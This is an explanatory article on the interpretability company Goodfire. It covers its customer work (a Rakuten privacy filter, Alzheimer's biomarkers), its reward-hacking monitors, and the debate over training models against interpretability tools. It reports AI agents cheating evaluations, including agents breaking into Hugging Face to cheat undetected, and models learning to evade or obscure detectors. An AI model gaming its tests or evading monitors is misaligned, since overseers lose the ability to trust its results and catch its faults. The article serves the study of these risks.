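The filter runs a second, small model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the model that answers the user. It uses only Llama's activations, not its text output. The software cuts each message into chunks of up to 128 tokens, runs them through Llama and takes the activation h for every token from layer 12. An SAE converts h into 32,768 feature values, nearly all of them zero. A classifier then puts the token into one of five classes: personal name, address, phone number, email address or none of these. In "Call Yuki on 555-0142", it should mark "Yuki" as a name and the digits as a phone number, so that Rakuten can delete those and keep the rest.

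The classifier is a random forest, a large set of small decision trees that vote on the answer. For comparison, Goodfire also trained probes directly on h, without the SAE. The SAE probes performed considerably better than these on Rakuten's real messages.

This surprised Goodfire's researchers, who knew about the Google DeepMind result and others like it. They suggest several explanations. The jump from invented to real messages may have been bigger than in earlier tests. Their SAE had 8 features for every number in the activation, while most earlier ones had 32, and they suspect that an SAE with more features generalises worse when training data is scarce. They were also classifying single tokens, not whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. On English alone, the SAE probes had no advantage in the main comparison, but they tended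 to do better, even in English, when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training data.

Myra Deng, now Goodfire's head of product, qualified the result in a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. She said that for hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, probes on raw activations had often done better than SAE probes in Goodfire's work. She thought the SAE had helped with Rakuten because the data was noisy, and said it hadn't helped where Goodfire had good data. Her account is close to what Google DeepMind's researchers found, even though she has a product to sell.

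### What it costs to screen a million messages

Goodfire also compared its probe with LLM judges using the F1 score, which combines the share of personal data a method finds with the share of the items it flags that are correct. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when the researchers simply asked it to pick out the personal data, while the probe on the same model's activations scored 96%. If each method's two shares were equal, the judge would miss 49 of every 100 items of personal data and the probe would miss 4.

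Larger judges did about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost roughly 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 roughly 500 times as much. Llama 3.1 8B as a judge costs slightly more than the probe, because it has to write out an answer, and it misses far more.

For a company with a million messages a day, that comes to $7,300 a year for the probe, $73,000 for GPT-5 Mini and $3.65 million for Claude Opus 4.1. The saving from replacing Opus would easily cover the work of building a probe, but replacing GPT-5 Mini would save only about $66,000 a year, which might not cover one engineer's salary. That saving would shrink if small judges became cheaper. In Goodfire's customer story, the probe costs 15 to 500 times less than the judges, a range slightly more favorable to the probe than the study's.

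The SAE probe's strongest competitor, ahead of both judges, was DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama that Goodfire fine-tuned on the same invented messages. DeBERTa equalled the probe when a method had to mark exactly the right tokens, and beat it when marking half of them was enough. Goodfire asks in the study why anyone would then use a probe, and replies, "For some contexts, you shouldn't!" It argues that once a company has Llama running alongside its main model, it can add a probe for another problem at almost no extra cost, while a fine-tuned model would need retraining or a second model beside it. So Rakuten gets the most from its purchase if it goes on to use probes for other problems.

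Rakuten deployed the filter, and Deng told Latent Space that it screens all user queries every day. She also said that Goodfire and Rakuten were exploring whether to work together on training and customising models. This is the most complete case of adoption in Goodfire's record. The filter protects privacy, which matters to Rakuten's users but has little to do with catastrophic risk. The gap between 51% and 96% is more interesting for safety, because it shows that a model's activations can contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. A lie detector would depend on such a gap, though in this case Llama was bad at the task rather than deceptive.

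### How Prima Mente's model detects Alzheimer's

Prima Mente is an AI neuroscience company with its own laboratory. Its 7-billion-parameter model, Pleiades, learned from human DNA and methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that helps control which genes a cell uses. Pleiades can analyze loose DNA fragments in blood, many of which come from dying cells. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports high accuracy in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

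But Prima Mente didn't know what Pleiades was relying on. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* explains that Prima Mente had to choose which of thousands of possible biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) to test in the laboratory on the way to regulatory approval. Goodfire's researchers joined Prima Mente's team as it finished training the model.

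Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes how the researchers first used probes on the last layer of Pleiades to see what information it held about each DNA fragment. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, and its position in the genome less well. This showed what information was available for the diagnosis, but not which of it the diagnosis relied on.

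To find that out, the researchers trained an SAE on the same layer and estimated how much a slight change in each feature would change the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's ability to recognise the disease, and all nine correlated closely with fragment length. They had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Doctors already study fragment lengths as a way to detect cancer early, but nobody had applied them systematically to Alzheimer's.

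The model's representation of length also made biological sense. When the researchers plotted the activations for fragments of different lengths, the points formed a U-shaped curve whose shape changed at certain lengths, including 167 base pairs. That is the length of DNA in one nucleosome, where DNA winds around a protein spool, plus the short link to the next.

Goodfire then tried to diagnose Alzheimer's without Pleiades. For each of 354 regions of the genome, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of unusually short fragments. With 2,478 candidate measures and only 81 people to learn from, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, some measures would separate the patients from the others by luck. The researchers therefore drew 100 random resamples of the group, selected measures using each one, and kept only those selected at least 90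 times. The new test was a logistic regression on the eleven that remained.

They tried it on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA, which had used a different method of diagnosis. The test based on fragment length scored 0.78 on AUROC, the ranking score that Google DeepMind used for its probes. Tests that Goodfire built in the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54, barely better than guessing. A test combining all three kinds of measure scored 0.84. It scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients, so it doesn't seem to respond to brain disease in general.

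With only 25 people, these numbers are very uncertain. Assuming 12 of them had Alzheimer's, moving one of those patients from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.08. The 95% confidence intervals for fragment length (0.56 to 0.95) and methylation (0.29 to 0.79) overlap a good deal. Goodfire acknowledges the small sample and warns that interpretability reveals what drives a model's predictions, which may be the disease or a quirk in how the clinics collected the blood.

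Other descriptions are less careful. On its website, Goodfire calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that others adapt to many tasks). Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Prima Mente Unlocks Early Stage Alzheimer's Diagnostics with Epigenome Model* said that Pleiades had demonstrated the new class of biomarkers. Both claims are premature while Prima Mente is still validating the result. The evidence does support the research post's smaller claim that interpretability can help scientists choose which hypotheses to test first. Interpretability led the team to a measure they would otherwise have ranked below methylation.

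Prima Mente also had fewer alternatives than Rakuten. Pleiades doesn't use language, so nobody can prompt it to explain its outputs, and an LLM judge would have no text to evaluate.

### Arc Institute, Radical AI, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft

Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, led the development of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from all branches of life. Goodfire searched the model for features and found some that match biological concepts, including stretches of DNA that code for proteins and shapes within the folded proteins. In August 2025 Goodfire also reported that Evo 2's activations contain something like the tree of life. Balsam explained to The Cognitive Revolution that because evolution produced the genomes, a model that learns to predict them should learn something about evolution.

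Balsam, Deng and several colleagues co-wrote the Evo 2 paper, which appeared in *Nature*. This looks like a research collaboration, with no sign that Arc paid for it. Goodfire has since used Evo 2 to predict which genetic variants cause disease. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* reports state-of-the-art results on 839,000 variants from ClinVar, a public database. Goodfire also released free predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar.

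The other partnerships are harder to assess. Goodfire announced one with Radical AI, a materials science company, in July 2025. Goodfire later worked on a model that generates candidate materials by gradually refining random noise, and got about 30% more viable candidates by feeding information from the model's activations back into the process. It doesn't name a client for that result, so the work may be unrelated to Radical AI. It also worked with a robotics team it doesn't name, tracing a robot's unstable behaviour to fragile features inside its model.

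Goodfire's February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, mentions both Microsoft and Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, but neither mention is reliable evidence of a sale. The work with Mayo Clinic is meant to produce new science and remove misleading patterns from medical models. Microsoft appears only in a list of "industry leaders" that have helped deploy Goodfire's technology, with no description of what it received.

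### The Series B round and Silico

In that February announcement, Goodfire said it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and the investors included Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and several earlier backers. Goodfire described two main uses for its platform. The first was the intentional design of models, which covers interpretable training and monitoring models while they run. For this use, it cited an experiment that had halved a language model's hallucinations. The second was scientific discovery, with the Alzheimer's result as the main example.

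Goodfire said it would work "deeply and selectively" with teams building high-stakes or frontier systems. Its valuation will make it hard to stay selective for long. If investors eventually expected the company to be worth ten times its yearly revenue (an invented multiple), it would need $125 million a year to justify that valuation. A company that had a little over 40 employees at the time would need 125 contracts a year at $1 million each.

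In April 2026, Goodfire introduced Silico, its attempt to sell the same expertise without sending its researchers. Goodfire describes it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs the experiments. A user might ask why a model fails on certain inputs, whether it relies on accidental patterns in its data, or whether parts of it are undertrained. Goodfire aims it at companies that train or fine-tune models, including language, biology, robotics, and vision models.

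Silico began as an internal tool. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that it had made Goodfire's research much faster, and that he particularly wanted alignment researchers to have the same advantage. A subscription costs $1,000 a month and includes enough credit for five to ten autonomous experiments a week. Goodfire offers grants to researchers in AI safety and the life sciences. Balsam said the company was "not currently making significant money at this price" and would keep working closely with large customers.

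Large customers will therefore probably continue to bring in the most revenue. A single $1 million contract brings in as much as 83 subscribers do in a year. To earn significant revenue, Silico also has to attract many customers besides interpretability researchers, who are too few to bring in much. The obvious candidates are companies that want better models.

Some of the early users fit that description. Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses, used Silico to look for ways to shrink the KV cache, the intermediate results a model stores while it writes. Prime Intellect, another AI company, used it to automate post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Another user rescued a training run that had collapsed. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* warned about this kind of use. None of these projects is alarming by itself, but they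 are better evidence for the warning than the essay's single example.

There were also safety uses. The researcher Cameron Berg used Silico to study introspection and found that models apparently couldn't detect whether he had inserted a concept into their activations, though they could accurately identify which concept it was. During a one-day hackathon, Goodfire's own staff built classifiers that detect dangerous requests to protein models, and guardrails against cyberattacks for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. But Goodfire subsidises the safety researchers who get grants, so they add to its costs rather than its revenue.

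### Baseten and monitors for reward hacking

In autumn 2026 Goodfire and Baseten launched monitors that read a model's activations while it works, which is closer to what safety researchers worry about. The monitors are based on research on reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training, or a good score on a test, without doing what the developer intended. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

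Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) opens with a much more serious case. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. Goodfire's researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and trained probes to detect it in real time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer while his staff were trying to understand the security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

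Reward hacking is a good example of the overlap that Marius Hobbhahn's argument for safety products depends on. A business has an ordinary reason to want an agent that fixes the bug rather than cheating, and a frontier developer needs to catch the same tendency to cheat in a far more capable system, even if neither cares about the other's problem.

Baseten also gives Goodfire a way to reach businesses that rent a model and so can't probe it themselves. Because Baseten runs the model for them, it has the activations and can offer the probe as part of its service. One agreement could in principle reach all of Baseten's customers, and that number may soon grow a lot. Dina (2026), in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*, reported in November that a new funding round could value Baseten at up to $30 billion, compared with $13 billion in June.

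How much this improves safety depends on how many customers switch the monitors on and how they respond to the alarms, neither of which can be known at launch. The monitors will also mostly be used on models already in service. They would help an ordinary company deal with a misbehaving agent, but they don't examine a frontier developer's unreleased model.

### Whether science pays for safety or replaces it

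The customer work falls into three rough groups, plus some uses of Silico that fit none of them.

| Customer or partner | Work | Group | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | Monitors for reward hacking | Safety-relevant | Joint launch, terms unknown |
| Rakuten | Removing personal data | Reliability | Customer, price unknown |
| Unnamed robotics team | Tracing unstable behaviour | Reliability | Unknown |
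| Prima Mente | Alzheimer's biomarkers | Science | Customer, price unknown |
| Arc Institute | Features in Evo 2 | Science | Shared authorship, no sign of a fee |
| Radical AI | Materials | Science | Partnership, terms unknown |
| Mayo Clinic | Medical models | Science | Partnership, terms unknown |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Partnership, terms unknown |
| Baseten, Prime Intellect | Efficiency and post-training | None of the three | Silico users |

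Scientific work is the largest group, and most of it has no direct connection with AI safety. The charitable view is that these customers pay for methods that safety needs anyway. Prima Mente had a model that worked, but nobody knew why, and the same is true of frontier models. Goodfire used probes and SAEs on Pleiades much as it does on language models. And because a biology model can't explain itself in words, researchers have to develop methods that don't depend on what a model says about itself, which they would also need for a model whose statements they couldn't trust.

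Goodfire's recent work on geometry is the best example of a method with uses in both fields, because it could improve control of protein models and chatbots. Balsam explained to The Cognitive Revolution that models often represent related concepts along a curve, such as a circle for the days of the week. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday cuts through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day, and the model's output gets worse. He thinks this is why Ember's users got nonsense when they steered too hard. Following the curve works better, and in a protein model it let Goodfire control how many blades a propeller-shaped protein has.

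Customers also influence what Goodfire studies. Deng told Latent Space that Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, spends a lot of time with customers, applies the best current methods to their problems, and chooses research topics based on where those methods fail. Goodfire began looking for successors to SAEs partly because SAEs had disappointed on practical detection tasks, and it resumed research on steering after finding that prompts and fine-tuning worked better than steering did. Safety researchers would probably have asked for both lines of research.

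This arrangement only reveals the failures that customers run into. Pleiades had no incentive to conceal that it was using fragment length, and scientific customers will not complain that a model deceived its examiners. Their hard problem is telling a real effect from an accident of the data. A company could become excellent at that without learning how to examine a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Work for science customers also takes up researchers' time, most obviously when Goodfire places them in a client's team.

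Better biology models could help people do harm as well as cure diseases, and Balsam said he was "pretty worried" about biological risk. The classifiers from the hackathon are a sensible response, but a company has to weigh their benefit against the danger it adds by improving the models.

So far, Goodfire's publications don't show scientific work crowding out its other research. In February 2026 it described collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* puts the data from a single layer at about 33 terabytes. In April it published on materials and genetic variants, in June on models that can detect when they are being tested and on problems in training data, and in September on reward hacking.

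It's harder to show that the science customers made the safety research possible. Goodfire had raised over $200 million from investors by February 2026, so it could have afforded the reward hacking study without them. The Alzheimer's project applied methods developed on language models to biology. A safety tool that began as work for a science customer would be stronger evidence for the charitable view. Balsam also doesn't describe science as a way to fund other work. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "accelerating science is the greatest mitzvah" and the whole reason to build AI. If Goodfire's leaders value the science for its own sake, they may keep doing it whether or not it helps with safety.

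## The dispute over using interpretability in training

Ember, the Rakuten filter and the Alzheimer's project all applied interpretability to models that had finished or nearly finished training. On 5 February 2026, the day Goodfire announced its Series B, it published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, in which Tom McGrath argued that interpretability should guide what a model learns during training. The proposal alarmed some people in AI safety, who wanted to reserve interpretability for checking models after training.

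### Learning arithmetic without becoming a pirate

McGrath compares training a large model to buying an astronomically expensive lottery ticket. Developers choose the data and the objective, train the model, evaluate it, change something and try again. He wants training to work more like a thermostat, with measurements and corrections along the way. He calls using interpretability to do this "intentional design."

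Models learn through backpropagation. After a model predicts a piece of text, backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction. The training software then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The list of proposed changes, called the gradient, mixes together everything the model could learn from the text.

McGrath's example is a text in which someone does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, McGrath used an SAE. For one token, let g be the change in the activation that would most improve the prediction (the gradient, apart from its sign). With zᵢ for the value of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, as before, he calculated

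zᵢ (vᵢ · g)

for every feature and averaged the results over the text. A high score means that training on this text would strengthen that feature. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the pirate direction was (1, 0) and the arithmetic direction was (0, 1). If g were (0.6, 0.3) and both features had the value 2, the pirate score would be 1.2 and the arithmetic score 0.6. In McGrath's real example, the text would also have strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which nobody meant to teach.

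Since the features have labels, a developer could write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and software would find the pirate features and block that part of the training. McGrath's more ambitious version adds a second language model to the training process. It would check every example against a written set of principles to determine what the model being trained should learn from it. He admits that the pirate case is a toy problem, since a developer could just write some arithmetic examples in ordinary English. But his method needs no extra data, and he hopes it will also catch lessons that nobody thought to look for.

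McGrath says that deleting the pirate part of the gradient does not stop a model from learning to talk like a pirate, because training on the same data still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to produce it. He calls this fighting backprop. The alternative is to change the training so that it no longer rewards the model for learning the unwanted behavior.

His favourite illustration, which he explained in a March podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, is a technique called inoculation prompting. Applied to the pirate text, it would mean adding an instruction to talk like a pirate during training. The instruction then accounts for the pirate talk, so the model has little reason to change its general habits, and developers remove the instruction afterwards. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a later Goodfire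 paper, call the general idea "explaining away" a concept. They describe four ways to do it: filtering the data, adding an instruction, steering the model during training, or correcting the reward directly. The last of these replaces the reward r with

r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose two answers contain the same correct sum, but the pirate version earns a reward of 3 and the plain version 2. If s is 1 for the pirate version and 0 for the plain one, and λ is 1, both earn 2, and the model gains nothing by talking like a pirate.

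McGrath wrote in February that algorithms for choosing among lessons already existed. He named several by other researchers but didn't describe Goodfire's own. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the company was being "a little bit more cagey" than he liked as a scientist. One reason was commercial, and the other was that if a line of research turned out to be dangerous, Goodfire would not want to have already published everything except the last step. Both reasons make sense, but they mean that outsiders have to judge intentional design by the results Goodfire chooses to release.

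### The hallucination experiment

The first of those results came out six days after the essay. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) set out to make a model invent fewer facts. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, and LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that need long factual answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. They held back 999 questions for the final evaluation.

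They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and gets a numerical reward for each. This works well for mathematics, where software can check the answer, but checking a long answer about medieval history is slow. Gemma's answers contained about 64 checkable claims each. The researchers' most reliable checker was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, with web search, but using it for every reward would have been far too expensive.

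They therefore had Gemini check a limited set of answers and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict its verdicts. One probe finds where each factual claim begins and ends, and a second estimates the chance that the claim is false. When that estimate is high enough, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. If Gemma had given the wrong year for a treaty, for instance, it could say it wasn't sure of the date or give the right one. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate the chance that the repair succeeded.

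The reward is the probe's estimate multiplied by two other scores, for the repair's readability and relevance. The original Gemma assigns both scores based on the text. A repair that scored 0.8 on the probe, 1 for readability and 0.5 for relevance would earn 0.4. Retractions are easier than corrections, so the researchers adjusted the rewards to keep the model from retracting everything, aiming for 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

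During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model being trained. If the probes were attached to the model being trained and backpropagation ran through them, the model could raise its score by changing its activations while still making things up. McGrath called this setup an "extremely bad idea". With the frozen copy, the model can raise its score only by changing what it writes. The researchers hoped it would then be easier for the model to write better repairs than to find words that fooled the probes.

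The headline result, 58% fewer hallucinations, combines three effects. If the original Gemma made 100 false claims, the trained model would make about 90 on its own. Inserting repairs while the model is still writing an answer prevents later mistakes that would have built on earlier ones, which lowers the number to about 55. The repairs themselves remove another 13, leaving 42.

Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes whenever someone uses the model, and on generating 32 versions of each repair and picking the best. Some of it needs no training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account for the web, reports that inserting the untrained Gemma's repairs reduced later mistakes by 24.9%. In its Series B announcement, Goodfire attributed the improvement to "interpretability-informed training", which overstates the role of training. The probes also caught only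 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model dealt properly with only 58% of those.

The side effects were small. The trained model's answers contained almost as many factual claims as before (63.4 per answer against 63.6), so it hadn't just become evasive. Gemini chose its answers over the original model's about half the time (50.9%). Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, and the score on the tenth, a broad knowledge test called MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

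The savings were much larger than Rakuten could have expected from replacing a cheap judge. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. These figures exclude the one-time cost of having Gemini label the probes' training data.

The probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 repairs, the success rate was essentially the same whether the probes ran on the trained model or the original. McGrath said he was surprised by how well the experiment had gone. When the team trained for longer, the model's writing became incoherent before the probes stopped working.

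This is good evidence that training on a probe's output doesn't always ruin the probe, but weaker evidence about safety. The comparison came from a single run, and Prasad and colleagues say that more training might change the result. They could also check the probes against Gemini and the web, but nobody can look up whether a model is lying about its intentions. The probes that still worked were the ones used in training, and the experiment didn't test whether a separate audit with different tools would still find hidden problems in the trained model.

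### The case for keeping interpretability out of training

The critics' argument starts from the need for a held-out test, which developers keep out of training so that the model isn't shaped to pass it. A teacher who drills pupils on the exact exam questions learns little from their marks. AI developers already train models to behave well, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions. Dario Amodei's proposed "MRI scan" for AI is supposed to supply better evidence, and McGrath himself says Anthropic plans to use interpretability as the test set.

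One critic explained why training on a model's internals differs from training on its outputs. If developers train a model's answers, they can still check the reasoning it writes before answering. If they train the written reasoning too, they can check the activations that produced it. But if they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, they have no earlier stage to check, and the model may simply have become harder to read.

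The argument also depends on the claim that training against a measure tends to make it less reliable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum discussion from the day after the essay, opens with the claim that optimisation pressure on an interpretability method eventually degrades it. The experimental evidence is mixed. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) report that models trained against detectors sometimes improve and sometimes learn to evade them, depending on the setup.

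Someone in the forum discussion asked whether splitting the gradient into labelled parts gets around the problem. The reply was that it would, but only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure moves into the parts they can't read. This is a serious difficulty for any method built on SAEs, because an SAE always leaves some of an activation unexplained, a limitation that Ember's design took into account. If the labelled features covered 90% of a lesson (an invented figure), a filter could remove every pirate feature and still let some piracy through in the remaining 10%. McGrath concedes that intentional design can only be as good as the tools for reading models, which he says still need a lot of work.

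Another participant in that discussion defended the idea with an example from human psychology. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see it. So the brain's reward system apparently responds to something inside a person's model of the world, yet most people don't learn to stop caring. The commenter took this as a reason to think that some ways of connecting internals to rewards could be very good for safety while others would make everything worse, and wanted a theory for telling them apart.

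The last premise is that a company that makes its money by improving models would have a reason to offer the training even if its founders shared the critics' worries. A customer who pays for fewer hallucinations can see the number drop, but may never find out if the same training makes the model harder to audit, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Some critics also couldn't see how Goodfire would justify its valuation without eventually helping to train frontier models, though McGrath told them that the leading developers were unlikely to be major customers.

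### Using one set of tools to train and another to test

McGrath accepts that there is "a real tension" between training with interpretability and testing with it. He suggests using different tools for each. A tool that runs at every training step has to use little compute, so developers could use SAEs or parameter decomposition there. They test a model thoroughly only once before release, so they could keep slower, more compute-intensive tools for that test. His examples are AI agents that investigate a model at length, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

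This would work well if the two kinds of tool failed for different reasons, but McGrath points out that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If training made a model violate that assumption, several tools could fail together. He hopes agents and oracles are flexible enough to keep working, but calls all such solutions hypothetical until somebody tests them extensively.

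Until then, Goodfire's leaders advise against using these methods where the stakes are high. In the podcast interview, McGrath said his first principle was "do no harm" and that nobody should use the techniques on a frontier model yet. He would first want evidence that intentional design doesn't make auditors worse at auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and others try to find it. Dan Balsam said he wouldn't recommend using the techniques to make a model less deceptive, and acknowledged that there might be some purposes for which nobody should ever use them. These concessions are significant because deception is the problem many people most want interpretability to solve.

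Balsam also said Goodfire has a commercial reason to be careful. The company sells guardrails that read a model's activations, and these would stop working if its training methods made models unreadable.

### Nanda's defence and the burden of proof

Neel Nanda, whose Google DeepMind team had stopped prioritising basic SAE research the year before, thought the critics were too quick to rule out research on using interpretability in training. He had done such research himself, as had researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and in Anthropic's fellowship programme. He argued that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and he saw no reason in principle why they should be free to train on a model's outputs but never on its internals. He thought researchers should investigate empirically which kinds of training do damage.

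He also thought the benefits could be large. Developers may want to reward a model for doing something for the right reasons, rather than only because it has noticed it is being tested. They can't easily tell the difference from its behavior, but its internals might show it.

Nanda's account of when such training is safe resembles McGrath's. Training tends to find the easiest way to a better score. The tool has to be extremely robust if a model can only succeed by breaking it, but if the model can also succeed by behaving as intended, the tool only has to be harder to break than the good behaviour is to learn. On this view, the hallucination experiment worked because correcting the facts was easier than fooling a probe on a frozen copy of the model.

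He thought some of these methods were safer than others. He was more worried about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, since that could gradually produce a model that no similar probe can read. He was also more worried about training away reward hacking, which might damage developers' ability to detect deception in general, than about teaching a model to write tidier code. He questioned how much useful detection ability was currently at risk, because he didn't yet trust any lie detector for AI and regarded the use of interpretability in Anthropic's published safety assessments as experimental.

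The critics replied that calling the question empirical reverses the burden of proof in practice. A developer with a useful technique will tend to assume it is harmless until somebody proves otherwise. They thought this had already happened with written reasoning, which some developers trained on before anyone had shown the effects. If a company now sold a method that seemed to eliminate reward hacking by training against an internal detector, developers would probably adopt it, even without a second detector they knew to be sound.

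Nanda answered that showing the damage should be fairly easy, and that someone outside Goodfire could do it. But he accepted that this might not stop developers, who would also have to believe the broken tool had been worth keeping. He had expected the difficulty of changing a frontier developer's training system to provide some protection. Other participants thought adding a probe's score to the rewards would take only a few days, and Nanda agreed that this would be easier than he had suggested.

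The critics' reply is a better argument against selling these methods than against studying them. Without research, developers could still try the methods, and nobody would know which are safe. Selling a product, however, could spread a method before anyone knows whether it is safe. One of the harsher critics came to support research on how large the damage is, but didn't consider Goodfire the best organisation to do it, partly because of its commercial focus.

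### Later experiments

Goodfire's next major result, a method it calls predictive data debugging, avoids part of the objection because most of the work happens before training. Bhalla and colleagues studied preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen response and a rejected one, and training moves the model towards the chosen kind. They ran both responses through a model with an SAE and recorded which features were stronger in the chosen ones. They then used groups of related features to predict what the model would learn.

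They tested this on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the nonprofit research institute Ai2 used to train its Olmo models. For broad changes, the predictions very closely matched what a small Llama model learned (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match). They were less accurate for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58), some of which made up about a thousandth of the data.

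Training on Dolci made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, partly because many chosen responses went along with requests presented as fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that correcting for this kept the general improvement from training without weakening the safeguards. The method also uncovered problems that developers would be unlikely to test for, including a group of stories in which characters kill the fish in a pond by passing gas.

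Goodfire reduced two other problems but couldn't eliminate them. After training, the model gave many more web links in answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented, and it flattered people who asked nonsensical physics questions. In a controlled test, the researchers altered the data for 5% of prompts until the model brought up goblins in about half its responses, then used all four ways of explaining away a concept to suppress the goblin mentions.

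The held-out test objection applies more strongly to some of these four methods than to others. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward trains the model against the probe, which is what the critics fear. Removing bad examples before training puts much less pressure on the tool because the model never receives a score from it. A developer worried about the objection could start with filtering, although Bhalla and colleagues found that their version, which removed individual tokens, worked less well than the other methods on diffuse traits such as overconfidence.

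*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a more direct use of probes, which aims to make a model's written reasoning match the strategy it is really using. The researchers read the strategy with a linear probe and trained the model towards reasoning that agreed with the probe's reading. Agreement improved significantly in 25 of 27 cases. This would be valuable for safety if the written reasoning had become more honest, but the result alone can't show that the probe remained accurate, because a linear probe both supplied the training signal and measured the improvement.

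### Revenue and the turn to training

Interpretability is easier to sell when it is used in training, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is valuable immediately, while an explanation of a model's behaviour is only worth paying for if the customer can act on it. McGrath also sees a scientific advantage, because researchers can measure whether training produced the intended result, whereas he has found most proposed interpretability benchmarks unconvincing.

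Goodfire presents the same work as its route to alignment. In its Series B announcement, the company describes its mission as being able to specify how AI behaves and to fix it when it goes wrong, and calls this "the value that we provide". Investors in that 2026 round can't have prompted the idea, because Eric Ho's July 2025 essay for Goodfire already had a section called "Editing & Intentional Design", though the company was already raising money and looking for customers by then.

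Training does not dominate Goodfire's published research. Its website lists 14 other pieces between the hallucination paper in February and the data debugging release in June, not counting a summary of one of them. Judging by their titles, only one is about changing what a model learns, and at least four are about evaluating or monitoring models. But this count probably understates the work on training, since McGrath said the company was holding some of it back.

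Intentional design also seems to have been a small part of what customers bought at first. Balsam said in March that Goodfire's contracts included guardrails and adapting models to customers' needs, but that much of the adaptation still used traditional training techniques. He expected more of it to become intentional design over time. Goodfire has since said it is building data debugging into Silico, which will give some of these methods to customers who may know much less about the risks than McGrath does.

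The commercial incentive to be careful that Balsam describes is strongest for failures that customers can see. If training broke Rakuten's privacy filter, personal data would start to leak and Rakuten would complain. But a deception detector broken by training would stop raising alarms, and the customer would probably conclude that the training had worked.

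## Goodfire and OpenAI: the February 2026 assurances and the November 2026 agreement

When Goodfire announced its Series B round in February 2026, someone on an AI safety forum asked whether $150 million for interpretability was a big deal. A critic replied that it was mildly so, mainly because there was now a company whose business was to measure misalignment with interpretability and then train against the measurement. In the same discussion, Tom McGrath gave several assurances about what Goodfire would and wouldn't do. In November 2026, Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI.

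### McGrath's answers to a critic

McGrath said he would endorse using interpretability to train a frontier model only if someone found a strong solution to the problem of training and testing with the same kind of tool. He also committed Goodfire to "not working on self-improving superintelligence", and was surprised that he needed to say so.

The critic pointed out that the leading AI companies openly say they intend to build such a system within two or three years. The critic asked whether the commitment would therefore stop Goodfire from serving them, and whether McGrath didn't expect them to be among his main customers.

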